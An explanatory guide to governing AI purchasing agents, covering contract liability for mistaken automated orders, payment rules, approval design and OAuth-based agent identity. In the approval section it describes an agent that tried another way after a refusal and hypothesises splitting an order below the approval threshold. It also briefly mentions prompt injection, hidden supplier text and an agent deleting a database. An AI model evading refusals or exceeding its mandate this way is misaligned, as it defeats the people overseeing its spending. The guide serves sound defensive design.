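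The furniture maker is better placed on this last point, because the quantity is a term of the contract. It will find it harder to show that the supplier knew of the mistake. If a sales clerk reads the order, realises that it must be wrong and accepts it anyway, the furniture maker has a good argument. If the supplier's system accepts the order automatically, the people who programmed that system probably never thought about profiting from misplaced zeros. At common law in Singapore, carelessness by the supplier would not be enough. A court there can also set a contract aside in equity if the other side should have known of the mistake, but only if there was also some unconscionable conduct. English courts doubt that this equitable route exists.

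It is uncertain how far *Quoine* applies to generative models, which can respond differently to the same prompt. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the problem of whose mental state counts when such a system makes a contract with no person involved at the time. The deployer's employees seem the best candidates, since they write the mandate and can stop the agent. The provider's engineers rarely know anything about the transaction.

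### Article 8 of the Model Law

UNCITRAL's drafters considered a special rule on unexpected actions unnecessary, and some feared that it would interfere with national contract law. They included one as an option for countries that want it. Under Article 8, the counterparty cannot rely on an automated action if two conditions are met:

- The party whose action it is could not reasonably have expected it.
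- The counterparty knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this party did not expect it.

The parties can agree otherwise, so a supplier's standard terms may exclude the rule. The rule covers programming faults and interference by third parties as well as the unpredictability of AI, so it could apply to an order caused by prompt injection. It does not cover human typing errors, so the furniture maker would need another argument if the workshop employee had typed 400.

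In the wrong-quantity case, the furniture maker would first have to show that it could not reasonably have expected this order. The supplier might reply that everyone knows generative models make errors and that the provider's documentation warns of them. UNCITRAL says that such information may be relevant but is not necessarily decisive, because the test concerns the particular action in its circumstances. The furniture maker could probably meet this test for one wrong quantity in several thousand orders, but probably not for a second extra zero a month later if it had done nothing after the first.

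The second condition depends on what the supplier knew. If it knew that every earlier order from the furniture maker was for 40 boards, it could reasonably be expected to realise that nobody at the furniture maker expected an order for 400, so it could not hold the furniture maker to it. If the supplier knew nothing about past orders, perhaps because this was the first, 400 boards at the usual price would look like ordinary business and the order would stand.

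An automated supplier may have past orders in its database that no employee has looked at. Article 8 covers what the supplier ought to have known, so the furniture maker has a stronger argument here than under *Quoine*. But sending the supplier the mandate could weaken that argument, because a supplier that has read about the €5,000 limit can say that an order for €4,800 looked approved.

### The European Law Institute's draft terms

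Companies can settle these points by contract without waiting for legislation. The European Law Institute, a membership organisation that drafts model rules, is working with UNCITRAL on terms that businesses can use. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), published as version 7 on 28 May, is a working draft that the Institute's governing bodies have not approved. According to the Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, the project is due to end in March 2027 and to produce consumer terms as well.

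The terms are meant for a framework contract between two companies that trade regularly, or for the rules of an online marketplace. Their central concept is the "unexpected outcome", for which the draft has three alternative definitions:

- Option A covers an action outside the parameters or purposes set out in the contract.
- Option B covers an action that the parties could not reasonably have expected, given the nature of the system and what the contract allows it to do.
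- Option C covers an action that deviates from the parameters or objectives the user has set in accordance with the contract.

The choice of option can change the result in the wrong-quantity case. Option A does not help if the contract repeats only the furniture maker's money limits, because an order for €4,800 is within those parameters. If the contract also sets a maximum of 100 boards per order, the same order is an unexpected outcome. Option B is close to Article 8, because the history between the parties affects what they could expect. Under option C, the result depends on whether the workshop's request for 40 boards counts as an "objective" the user set. If only the limits in the mandate count, the AI agent complied with them all.

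The table shows how the result changes with what the supplier knew.

| Test | Supplier knew that past orders were always for 40 boards | Supplier did not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 8 | The supplier probably can't rely on the order, if the furniture maker could not reasonably have expected it | The order stands |
| ELI option A, money limits only | Not an unexpected outcome | Same |
| ELI option A, with a maximum of 100 boards | Unexpected outcome | Same |
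| ELI option B | Probably an unexpected outcome | Probably not |
| ELI option C | Unexpected outcome if the request for 40 counts as an objective | Same |

Suppliers have good reason to hesitate under Option C, because they could deliver an order in good faith and then learn that it conflicted with settings they had never seen.

#### Consequences of an unexpected outcome

The draft's attribution term starts from the rule that each party bears the legal effects of its own system's actions. It then offers four options, A to D, for unexpected outcomes. Under option A, the user is not bound. Under option B, the user can object promptly to an action it could not reasonably have expected, but the order is cancelled only if the other party agrees. Option C releases the user, requires prompt notice, and lets the user accept the order if it turns out to be useful. Option D also requires prompt notice,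 and a user who fails to give it must honour the order.

The fourth alternative is a reasonable compromise for the furniture maker. The furniture maker would escape an order for 400 boards if the order met the contract's definition, and the supplier would find out quickly, perhaps before cutting the timber. The first three leave more to argue about. None of them requires the supplier to have known of the error, so a contract can protect the deployer more than Article 8 does.

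In return, each party must make the settings of the system it deploys match the parameters in the contract, and warrants that it has done so. If the contract contains the €12,000 weekly limit but the furniture maker never configured it, the furniture maker is in breach.

The parties can also define which systems are "eligible", by naming them, by setting technical or functional requirements, or by allowing any suitable system. The draft offers three alternatives if a party uses an ineligible system. The first leaves the system's actions outside the contract's terms and subject to the general law. The second treats its use as a breach of contract. The third makes the party honour whatever the system does and compensate the other side for any loss, with an optional addition that stops the party from arguing that the outcome was unexpected. A deployer could easily use an ineligible system by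 accident, for example if the contract names a particular model version and the provider replaces it.

#### The rules for consumers

The European Law Institute adopted its model rules on digital assistants on 15 April 2025 (European Law Institute, *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). The rules are model legislation, so once a country enacted them, consumers would be protected without having to negotiate. Suppliers of an assistant would have to let the consumer confirm purchases, object to them or opt out (European Law Institute, *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, 2025). Article 22 limits how far the assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations.

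The main objection, raised by the law professor Sophia Tang at the webinar, is that it may be unfair for traders to suffer when a customer's assistant behaves unpredictably. The furniture maker would be such a trader if it sold tables to the public. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission thought that some provisions might go too far and discourage innovation.

### When a consumer's AI agent makes the wrong payment

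A consumer who can't cancel a purchase may try to get the money back from the bank, for example if she lets an AI agent pay for groceries from her account and it buys a coffee machine.

In the US, Regulation E governs electronic payments from consumer accounts. As reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, it defines an unauthorised transfer as one that another person makes without actual authority and that does not benefit the consumer. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave a card or login to, until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use them. The CFPB (2016), the federal regulator for consumer finance, applies this exclusion to a relative or co-worker who exceeds the permission given, so the consumer is fully liable until she notifies the bank.

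By analogy, the shopper pays for the coffee machine. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, treats the dispute between user and bank as largely settled in the bank's favour. The Consumer Bankers Association, more cautiously, writes that the limits on consumers' liability "may not apply". *New Reg E Liability* (2026), from another law firm, Dickinson Bradshaw, points out that banks must also correct "incorrect" transfers and could end up paying for AI agents' errors. Calling the coffee machine payment "incorrect" would stretch the word, since the bank paid exactly the sum it was told to pay.

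The regulation refers to a "person" with access. Chargeflow (2026), a company that handles payment disputes, notes that the regulation does not settle whether an AI agent counts as one. Even if an AI agent does not count as a person, the shopper may gain little, because a bank could then say that the agent was her tool and that she made the payment herself. Goodwin considers the real open question to be her claim against the platform that ran the agent.

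Credit cards have a different test, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special credit card provisions* (2014). Use of a card is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. A shopper who stores her card with an AI agent has probably given it apparent authority. However, Chargeflow reports that this is untested and that it found no CFPB guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

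Card companies can offer more protection than the law requires. Fortune (2026) reported in April that American Express had announced protection against erroneous purchases by registered AI agents. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* (2026) promises this protection for the future, and only if the AI agent has sent proof of what the customer intended to buy. By November, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* had described it as the only such protection from a card provider. A customer should check that the protection has started and that her AI agent is registered.

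EU law puts more weight on the individual payment. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, though she can consent to a series of payments in advance. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment at once, and a record that someone used her credentials does not necessarily prove consent. The shopper can argue that she agreed to buy groceries but not a coffee machine. The bank can reply that she consented to whatever the AI agent chose, or that sharing her credentials was gross negligence, which would make her liable for the loss.

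She may have another option if the seller initiated the payment under a general authorisation that did not state the amount. The directive allows a refund within eight weeks if the sum was more than she could reasonably have expected, given her past spending. That would not cover a coffee machine that cost no more than her usual groceries. How courts will apply these rules to AI agents is unsettled. EU negotiators agreed on replacement legislation in November 2025, so anyone relying on the directive needs to check which text is in force. Chargeflow reports a UK Treasury consultation on payments by AI agents.

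A refund from the bank doesn't cancel the sale, so the seller may still claim the price. These protections also do little for the furniture maker, because Regulation E covers only consumer accounts and the EU directive lets banks and business customers agree to drop several of its protections.

### Contract terms to ask for

With a regular supplier, the furniture maker should negotiate these terms before the AI agent places its first order:

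- The contract states the maximum quantity per order as well as the limits of €5,000 per order and €12,000 per week. The supplier can then recognise an order that the AI agent had no authority to place.
- An order above 100 boards does not bind the furniture maker until a named employee has confirmed it. This would have stopped the order for 400.
- The furniture maker can reject an unexpected outcome by notice within a fixed period, such as one working day after the supplier confirms the order. "Promptly" invites a dispute.
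- If it rejects an order in time, it pays the supplier's transport and restocking costs up to a stated sum. A supplier has little reason to accept the previous term without this one.
- The contract describes eligible systems by what they must be able to do, so that a routine model update does not put the company in breach.

A small buyer may not get all of this from a large supplier. The confirmation step is the one to insist on, because it costs the supplier little and prevents the loss instead of shifting it to the other party.

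The Model Law leaves any claim against the provider to other law, so the business should review the provider's contract separately. Providers often disclaim responsibility for transactions. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a disclaimer placing all responsibility on the user may be unenforceable in some cases, but a business customer should not count on that. The furniture maker should ask for a contract that compensates it when the product exceeds a limit it was supposed to enforce or when the provider's security failure causes an order. It also needs advance notice of model changes and access to the records that would show where the extra zero came from.

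The cap on liability matters as much as the promise to compensate. If the furniture maker pays the provider €100 a month and the contract limits claims to one year's fees, the furniture maker can recover at most €1,200 of a €4,320 loss. A cap of at least €12,000 would cover what the mandate lets the AI agent spend in a week. If the provider refuses, the furniture maker can look for insurance or reduce how much the AI agent may spend without a person's approval.

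## Decide what the AI agent may do alone and what a person must approve

Contracts will not shift every loss to someone else, so the furniture maker has to decide which errors it can afford. The AI agent can take some actions alone, but a person should check the ones that could cost too much. People often approve an AI agent's requests without looking at them properly, so the company also has to keep these requests rare enough that someone will consider each one carefully.

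### Sorting actions into four classes

The company asks four questions about each output in its inventory:

- How much could an error cost? The usual price is a poor guide, as the wrong-quantity case shows.
- Can the company undo the action, and until when? IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists entering into a contract as hard to reverse because it creates further obligations.
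- Does the action affect anyone else?
- Must a person decide? Article 22 of the GDPR can require this for decisions about individuals, and a contract may require a named employee's signature.

An AI agent's effects on other people can matter even when little money is involved. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber security agency, commented on a news report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also took another customer off a waiting list, which it could not reverse and a spending limit would not have prevented.

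The strictest of the four answers decides the class:

- Free actions create no duties and are easy to correct. The AI agent can take them alone.
- Capped actions bind the company, but it can afford the loss. The AI agent can take them alone up to a limit per action and per week.
- Actions approved in advance could cost more, are hard to undo, or have a serious effect on someone else. A person has to agree before they take effect.
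- Forbidden actions stay with people, because the possible loss is too great, nobody could properly check the AI agent's proposal, or there is no need to automate them.

For the purchasing agent, this gives the following result:

| Action | Class | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for prices, or compare them for the purchasing manager | Free | Creates no duty |
| Order up to €2,000 from an approved supplier | Capped | Binding, but the company can afford an error |
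| Order for more than €2,000 and up to €5,000 | Approved in advance | Size of the loss |
| Agree to a supply contract of up to 12 months | Approved in advance | Hard to undo |
| Send a supplier a forecast | Approved in advance | The supplier may rely on it |
| Reject goods or end a contract | Approved in advance | Changes rights without a reply |
| Pay an invoice | Forbidden | Payment could ratify an order nobody has checked |
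| Submit a customs declaration | Forbidden | Needs a specialist |
| Drop a self-employed carpenter | Forbidden | A person may have to decide |
| Order above €5,000 or from an unapproved supplier | Forbidden | Outside the company's limits |

Dayos, a Singapore software company that IMDA uses as a case study, sorted its internal IT requests in a similar way. It scored each type of request by how severe an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its AI agent handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. The test of whether a person could realistically review each step is worth copying, because an approval requirement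 is useless if nobody has the time or knowledge to do the review.

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK recommend that a system's designers or operators, rather than the AI agent, decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, hidden text from a supplier could cause it to classify a large order as routine.

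### The mandate in full

Under the limits described so far, the AI agent could place a €4,800 order alone. The full mandate requires a person to approve orders above €2,000 and keeps €5,000 as the absolute maximum.

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Principal | The furniture maker |
| Purpose | To buy materials for open requests from the workshop |
| Permitted without approval | Asking for and comparing prices; orders of up to €2,000 from approved suppliers |
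| Permitted with approval | Orders above €2,000; supply contracts; forecasts; notices that reject goods or end a contract |
| Forbidden | Everything else, including payments, customs declarations and changes to the supplier list |
| Limits | €5,000 per order or contract; €12,000 per week across all suppliers; contracts of no more than 12 months, without automatic renewal |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027; for each purchase, as soon as the workshop's request is complete or withdrawn |
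| Passing authority on | Another AI agent may collect prices for one request, for up to 24 hours. Nobody else may order, sign or give notice under this mandate |
| Revocation | The purchasing manager, her deputy or the finance director, each acting alone |
| Owner | Anna Keller, purchasing manager |

The €5,000 limit applies to a contract's total price over its full term. If it applied to each monthly delivery, the AI agent could agree to a contract worth €60,000 over a year.

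The "everything else" entry is there because software can do whatever its access allows. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), a digital identity standards body, distinguishes what a system can do from what it has the right to do. A human buyer who is unsure about that right might stop and ask, but Bucci and Lu warn that an automated system may carry on.

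Bucci and Lu also point out that someone may revoke authority while the AI agent is using it. The company should decide beforehand what happens to an order already on its way. Here, Keller would contact the supplier and try to cancel the order, since revoking the agent's authority doesn't undo a sale.

### Five ways delegated authority fails

A mandate can fail even when every system works as designed. Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, another DIF draft, describe five ways in which this happens:

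- The authority has poor bounds. It may be wider than the task requires, or two harmless permissions may combine into a dangerous one. An AI agent that can add approved suppliers and order from approved suppliers can buy from anyone.
- Nobody can attest to it. The furniture maker has a list of orders and a folder of mandates, but nothing that links an order to the mandate behind it.
- Nothing enforces it at the right time. A system checks the AI agent's authority when it logs in on Monday but not when it places an order on Thursday, after Keller has revoked the mandate.
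- Authentication fails or proves too little. A thief may be using the AI agent's credentials. Even if the credentials are in the right hands, they show who is acting and not whether that party should still be acting.
- The AI agent misinterprets it. Asked for the cheapest boards, it buys some that are too thin for table tops. The order breaks no limit, but it isn't what the workshop meant.

All of these problems get worse over time. Bucci and colleagues call it "ghost execution" when an AI agent keeps acting on valid credentials after the reason for its authority has gone. Suppose the workshop stops making a certain table but the AI agent still orders boards for it every Monday. Each order is within the limits and the access token still works. An expiry date in June would stop the orders, but only after months of unwanted boards. So the mandate also ties each purchase to an open request,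 which someone has to close when the workshop stops making the table.

Another question in the draft is whether the person who granted the authority can still change or withdraw it. If only Keller could revoke the mandate, the AI agent could keep acting unsupervised while she was in hospital.

Advice conflicts on whether an AI agent should be able to pass its authority to others. IMDA recommends that it generally should not. Bucci and colleagues consider a complete ban a failure in itself, because people then share credentials that carry full powers. They would let an AI agent pass on some of its authority, but never more than it has. The furniture maker's mandate follows Bucci and colleagues for price enquiries, which commit nobody, and IMDA for everything binding.

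The draft relies on examples and doesn't measure how common each failure is. Its categories also overlap, since ghost execution could equally be classed as poor bounds or poor enforcement. It is most useful as a checklist for reviewing a mandate that looks complete.

### What makes an approval meaningful

Keller can only judge an order if she sees exactly what will happen. A message such as "Place order with approved timber supplier?" is accurate for both 40 boards and 400. For the wrong-quantity case, she needs something like this:

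```text
Workshop request:      40 boards
Proposed order:        400 boards at €12 = €4,800
Usual order:           40 boards
Total for this week:   €4,800 of €12,000
Supplier may cancel:   until 16:00 today
```

These facts should come from the workshop's request and the company's purchasing records. If the model writes the summary, it may repeat its own error. An approval should cover only the order as shown on the screen, so any later change to the quantity needs a new approval.

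Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how the information shown to people affects what they approve. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated AI agent, half of them harmful. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the harmful requests. This fell to 43.3% when they saw the exact details, and to 32.5% when they also saw the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. A fourth display combined the same facts as the log into a statement of the consequence, and people approved 24.2%, though this last drop could be due to chance. Approval of harmless requests fell slightly, from 91.7% with the short description to 85.8% with the fourth display.

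Real requests are harmful far less often, so these percentages do not predict what would happen in a purchasing department. But the study shows why an approver needs the history. In one example, a user allows an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so the final request seems harmless.

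The same applies to the weekly total. If Keller receives three requests for €4,800 on different days and each shows only the current order, she could approve all three. A gate should refuse the third, but she should also be able to see the total for the week.

The approver needs enough time and the right knowledge. The median decision in the study took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 with the most effective display. Someone checking a timber order may also have to look at a drawing or call the workshop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. If requests exceed that limit, the company should add reviewers, slow the system down or pause less important AI agents.

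Finally, a refusal must also stop the AI agent from pursuing the same purchase another way. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle such permissions, refused several requests, but the agent then tried another way. If Keller refuses an order for 400 boards, the purchasing agent might split it into three orders of about €1,600 each, all below the approval threshold. Her refusal should therefore put the workshop's whole request on hold until she releases it.

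If nobody replies, the order should not go out. But if a request to reject a defective delivery goes unanswered for one working day, it should go to Keller's deputy and then to the finance director, because the company could lose its rights by waiting.

### How often people approve without checking

The largest experiment on this comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company replaced most approval prompts in its coding agent with an automated check. Users had been approving 97% of the prompts. That alone doesn't prove they were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe. However, the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval, so they were able to say no when the decision was bigger.

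To test how carefully people review approval prompts, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People may do better at work, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, although they did know they were being evaluated. Having less to lose doesn't explain as easily why the refusal rate fell during a session.

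Many users also avoid approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents that work with people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the system had approved actions automatically, for example because the user had switched the prompts off. In 31, the prompts did not make the effect of a command clear.

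Other evidence favours asking each time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated AI agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants decided whether to approve each action as it came up. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. The rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than individual approval did.

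The rules failed mainly because people postponed the decision. They set 114 of 140 rules to "ask" and then often said yes when prompted. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. The study used only 18 actions, so it could not show how well someone approving actions one at a time would do after hundreds. People's approval of unwanted actions is a good reason for the furniture maker to forbid an action outright when the answer should always be no.

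### What a full review costs

Suppose a manufacturer's AI agent places 1,000 orders a week and a person needs 3 minutes to check each one properly. Checking them all takes 50 hours, more than one employee's working week. If 6% of the orders are above €2,000, checking only those 60 takes 3 hours.

The company then accepts that 940 orders go out each week without human review. It could lose up to €2,000 on each, so without a weekly cap it could lose at most €1.88 million a week. The likely loss is much smaller, but errors may not be independent. An outdated price list could cause errors in hundreds of orders before anyone noticed, and an attacker who knew the threshold could keep each order just below it.

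At €40 an hour, the 47 hours saved each week are worth €1,880. If reviewers caught every error, checking the small orders would be worthwhile once their errors cost more than €1,880 a week. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, as in Anthropic's experiment, the errors would have to cost about €13,800 a week. A purchasing clerk may well be more careful than a software tester, so the manufacturer should measure its own rate before using either figure.

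The company could also check a random 5% of the small orders after they have gone out, which means 47 orders and about 2 hours 20 minutes of work a week. If 1% of small orders are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in the sample is roughly 38% in one week and 85% over four weeks. This is too slow to prevent a particular loss, but the company would learn whether €2,000 is the right threshold.

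### Strict approval or fewer approvals

Official guidance supports human approval but differs on how much to require. Both documents below are recommendations, and neither suggests a sum of money above which a person should decide.

| Question | IMDA | Australian Signals Directorate and partners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which tasks are suitable? | Depends on a risk assessment | Only low-risk, non-sensitive ones |
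| When must a person approve? | For high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and others the user chooses | Before any high-impact action |
| Can an AI agent pass authority on? | Generally not | Not without approval, an expiry time and a record of each grant |

IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale. Yet its examples of irreversible actions include sending communications and making payments, which, taken literally, would mean an employee has to approve every price enquiry. Elsewhere it describes requiring approval only for payments above a set amount, which is closer to how a purchasing department works. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency similarly recommends that people be able to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions, with written escalation routes.

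The case for strict approval is that a person may know things that no rule covers. Keller might know that the workshop is about to discontinue a table, or that a supplier is close to bankruptcy. A pause also lets her stop an order while doing so is still free. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that AI agents may behave unexpectedly, and advise companies to prioritize reversibility and risk containment over efficiency until security practices mature.

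Critics reply that routine approval provides less control than it appears to. Bucci and colleagues argue that if a system asks about everything, people will reasonably grant it broad authority just to stop the interruptions. In practice, Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Routine approval also creates a legal risk. If Keller approves 400 boards without reading the request, the furniture maker will find it harder to argue that it could not reasonably have expected the order. People may also be tempted to blame her for an error she had only ten seconds to find.

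The critics are right about routine orders, but their argument is much weaker for large or irreversible ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes, and its automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands. For the furniture maker, this supports a cap on small orders and a careful check of the few above €2,000.

The company still has to find out whether that check works. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change a request and how quickly they respond. These figures are easy to collect but ambiguous, since a reviewer might rarely refuse requests because the AI agent rarely makes mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting known errors among the requests. Once a month, the finance director could add a fake order for 400 boards that the system will never send. If Keller approves it, the company should improve what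 she sees, send her fewer requests, or lower the €5,000 limit until she catches the next one.

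## Give the AI agent its own identity and limited credentials

The mandate lets the AI agent place orders of up to €2,000 alone, while larger ones need Anna Keller's approval. The furniture maker's systems can apply this rule only if they can tell the AI agent's requests from Keller's. Security specialists distinguish three things:

- Authentication establishes who is acting, in this case the purchasing agent.
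- Authorisation determines what that party may do, such as ordering from approved suppliers.
- Delegation establishes on whose behalf it acts. The purchasing agent uses part of Keller's authority to buy. Keller in turn acts for the furniture maker, which remains the principal in law.

If the AI agent logs in correctly and then orders €50,000 of oak, authentication has worked and authorisation has failed.

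### What a shared login or key loses

The quickest way to connect the AI agent is to give it Keller's username and password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes this as a common pattern that leaves gaps in accountability. If the AI agent orders 400 boards, Keller appears in the log as the buyer. Keller's login also lets the AI agent pay invoices and change the supplier list, both of which the mandate forbids.

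That log entry could weaken the furniture maker's legal position. If Keller's login is the only evidence, the supplier can argue that she typed the extra zero herself, and Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law does not cover typing errors.

Another shortcut is an API key, a string of characters that a system accepts from any program that presents it. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) call permanent API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity because they don't show who is using them and are hard to replace. Their paper is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. If the purchasing agent shares a key with the stock and accounting programs, revoking the key stops all three. Keys also leak easily. NIST notes that they often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. The coding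 agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token from an unrelated file.

A person can also leak a password by typing it into a chat with the AI agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way of connecting models to tools, has a feature for asking the user for more information, and NIST warns that an AI agent could use it to ask for a password. Kasselman and colleagues would let only the program around the model hold credentials, because prompt injection could make the model reveal them.

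That program needs an identity for the AI agent. Kasselman and colleagues would give each agent one permanent identifier, for example `spiffe://furniture.example/purchasing-agent`. The format comes from SPIFFE, a set of open specifications for identifying programs. Anyone can copy an identifier, so the agent also needs a credential with a cryptographic key that proves the identifier is its own. Before issuing the credential, the identity system checks facts about the agent's program, such as where it is running and which software it contains. The credential soon expires, and the system repeats the checks when renewing it.

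*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), proposes also tying a high-risk agent's identity to a signed list of the approved code and model version, and blocking important actions if the running software doesn't match. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't inspect the model, so it has to rely on the version name the provider reports.

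### How OAuth gives a program limited access

OAuth 2.0 is an IETF standard from 2012 that lets a person give a program limited access without sharing a password. Suppose the furniture maker moves its suppliers' passwords into a small purchasing service, which fetches prices and places orders. The application that runs the AI agent now needs permission from the company's login service to use the purchasing service. It gets this permission as follows:

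1. An administrator registers the application with the login service. The application receives a client identifier and has its own key to prove who it is.
2. The application sends Keller's browser to the login service with a list of the permissions it wants. OAuth calls each one a scope, such as `prices:read` or `orders:create`.
3. Keller logs in on the login service's own page, so the application never sees her password. The page shows her the application's name and the scopes, and she consents or refuses.
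4. If she consents, the login service sends her browser back to the application with a one-time code.
5. The application sends the code directly to the login service and proves its own identity. In return it receives an access token that works for a fixed time, such as an hour.
6. The application attaches the token to each request to the purchasing service. That service checks the login service's signature, the expiry time and the scopes before it does anything.
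7. When the token expires, Keller has to consent again, unless the login service also issued a refresh token. This is a longer-lasting credential that the application can exchange for new access tokens.

Keller agreed that the application could create orders, but she did not approve each one. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* points out that in ordinary software, a click on a button clearly records what the user intended, whereas an AI agent may have to interpret a forwarded email thread or a photographed invoice. The agent could therefore misread a supplier's email and place an order that Keller never meant to authorize.

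Scopes are also too coarse for the mandate, because `orders:create` covers a €50 order as well as a €50,000 one. A later standard, RFC 9396, adds structured details such as a maximum amount. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), another IETF draft, uses the scope as an outer boundary and puts the exact conditions in a policy that the receiving service checks on each request.

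Their draft also suggests a way to handle approvals. If a person has to decide, the login service sends the application the address of a consent page. The application then keeps checking until the person has answered. For an order of 200 boards at €12, Keller's approval could produce a token valid only for that supplier, quantity and price. If the AI agent changed the quantity afterwards, the purchasing service would reject the order.

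Some of the AI agent's rights don't need to come from Keller. CoSAI separates an agent's own rights from those it exercises for someone else. The purchasing agent could read general price lists overnight under its own identity and need a delegated token only to place an order.

### Naming the AI agent in the token

The token from step 5 identifies Keller and the application, but not necessarily the AI agent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a third IETF draft, explains that several agents may run behind one registered application, so the application's identifier doesn't show which agent acted.

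Token exchange, which the IETF standardised as RFC 8693 in 2020, can add the missing name. The application sends the login service Keller's token and the AI agent's own credential. The login service checks both and whether this agent may act for Keller. If so, it issues a new token that names the agent in a field called `act`, short for "actor".

RFC 8693 also allows tokens without the `act` field. With such a token, the purchasing service cannot distinguish the AI agent from Keller, which is the same problem the shared password caused. The furniture maker should therefore request a test token and check that it contains `act` before relying on tokens to identify the agent.

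For the purchasing agent, the content of a token could look like this, with the key's fingerprint shortened:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.furniture.example",
  "aud": "https://purchasing.furniture.example",
  "sub": "anna.keller",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://furniture.example/purchasing-agent" },
  "client_id": "purchasing-app",
  "scope": "prices:read orders:create",
  "authorization_details": [{
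    "type": "purchase_order",
    "workshop_request": "W-0417",
    "suppliers": "approved",
    "max_order_eur": 2000
  }],
  "cnf": { "jkt": "k3Xv...9QmE" },
  "iat": 1796634000,
  "exp": 1796637600,
  "jti": "tok-7731"
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| `iss` | The login service that issued the token |
| `aud` | The only service that should accept it |
| `sub` | The person whose authority the agent is using |
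| `act` | The AI agent that is acting |
| `client_id` | The registered application through which it acts |
| `scope` | The general permissions |
| `authorization_details` | The exact limits, here for one workshop request |
| `cnf` | A fingerprint of the key that the sender must hold |
| `iat` and `exp` | The times of issue and expiry in seconds since 1970, here 9:00 and 10:00 UTC on 7 December 2026 |
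| `jti` | A serial number for this token |

The login service signs the token's content, so nobody can raise the €2,000 limit to €20,000 without invalidating the signature. Anyone who obtains the token can usually still read it, so it should not contain secrets. The limits work only if the purchasing service checks each order against them. If it does, it will refuse the €4,800 order with the wrong quantity until Keller approves it.

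CoSAI uses both names in its example of an invoice-processing agent. The agent reads invoices, compares them with purchase orders, proposes payments and can make small ones by itself. It has separate credentials for the document store, the purchasing records and the payment system, with read-only access to the first two. When an employee in accounts payable starts a session, the agent also receives a token that names both the agent and the employee. The payment system allows a payment only if the agent has the role "invoice-agent", the employee has the role "AP-analyst", the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on the approved list and the risk score is below 70.

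An attacker who takes over a different agent in the same employee's session therefore can't use it to make payments. But the rule applies to each payment separately, so ten payments of 5,000 would all pass unless the risk score rose in response. The example illustrates a design, and CoSAI does not report testing it.

### Making a stolen token useless

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which means it works for anyone who has a copy. Someone who finds the purchasing agent's token in a log could place orders until 10:00.

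The `cnf` field prevents this by tying the token to a key. One way to do it is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which the IETF standardised as RFC 9449 in 2023:

1. The application creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the login service.
2. The login service puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
3. For every request, the application uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the time, the address it is contacting and a fingerprint of the token.
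4. The purchasing service checks that the signature comes from the key named in the token and refuses the request if it does not.

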